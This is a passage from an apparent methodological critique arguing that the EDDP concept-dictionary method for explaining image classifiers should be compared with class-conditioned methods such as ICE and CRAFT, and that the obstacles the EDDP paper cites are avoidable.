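
These are good reasons to keep the scores separate and to report the original dictionaries alongside the adapted ones, but weaker reasons not to compare at all, because people use both kinds of dictionary for the same jobs. Doumanoglou and colleagues use EDDP to explain why the network classified a photograph as a baseball field, and ICE and CRAFT are also meant to explain classifications. Someone who wants such an explanation can reasonably ask which dictionary gives a better one. There may still be no overall winner, because no score can measure how much a better explanation matters compared with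 a fuller account of the layer.

The obstacles the EDDP paper mentions are also avoidable. NMF reduces to single neurons only when the dictionary is about as large as the latent space, and the paper's own experiments ran it with 384 and 448 directions. Gradient re-ranking has several class-free versions. The paper also acknowledges that PCA and NMF could be less effective in its class-agnostic setting than in the class-conditioned methods built on them. A better score than plain PCA and NMF therefore wouldn't show whether EDDP explains a class better than ICE or CRAFT.
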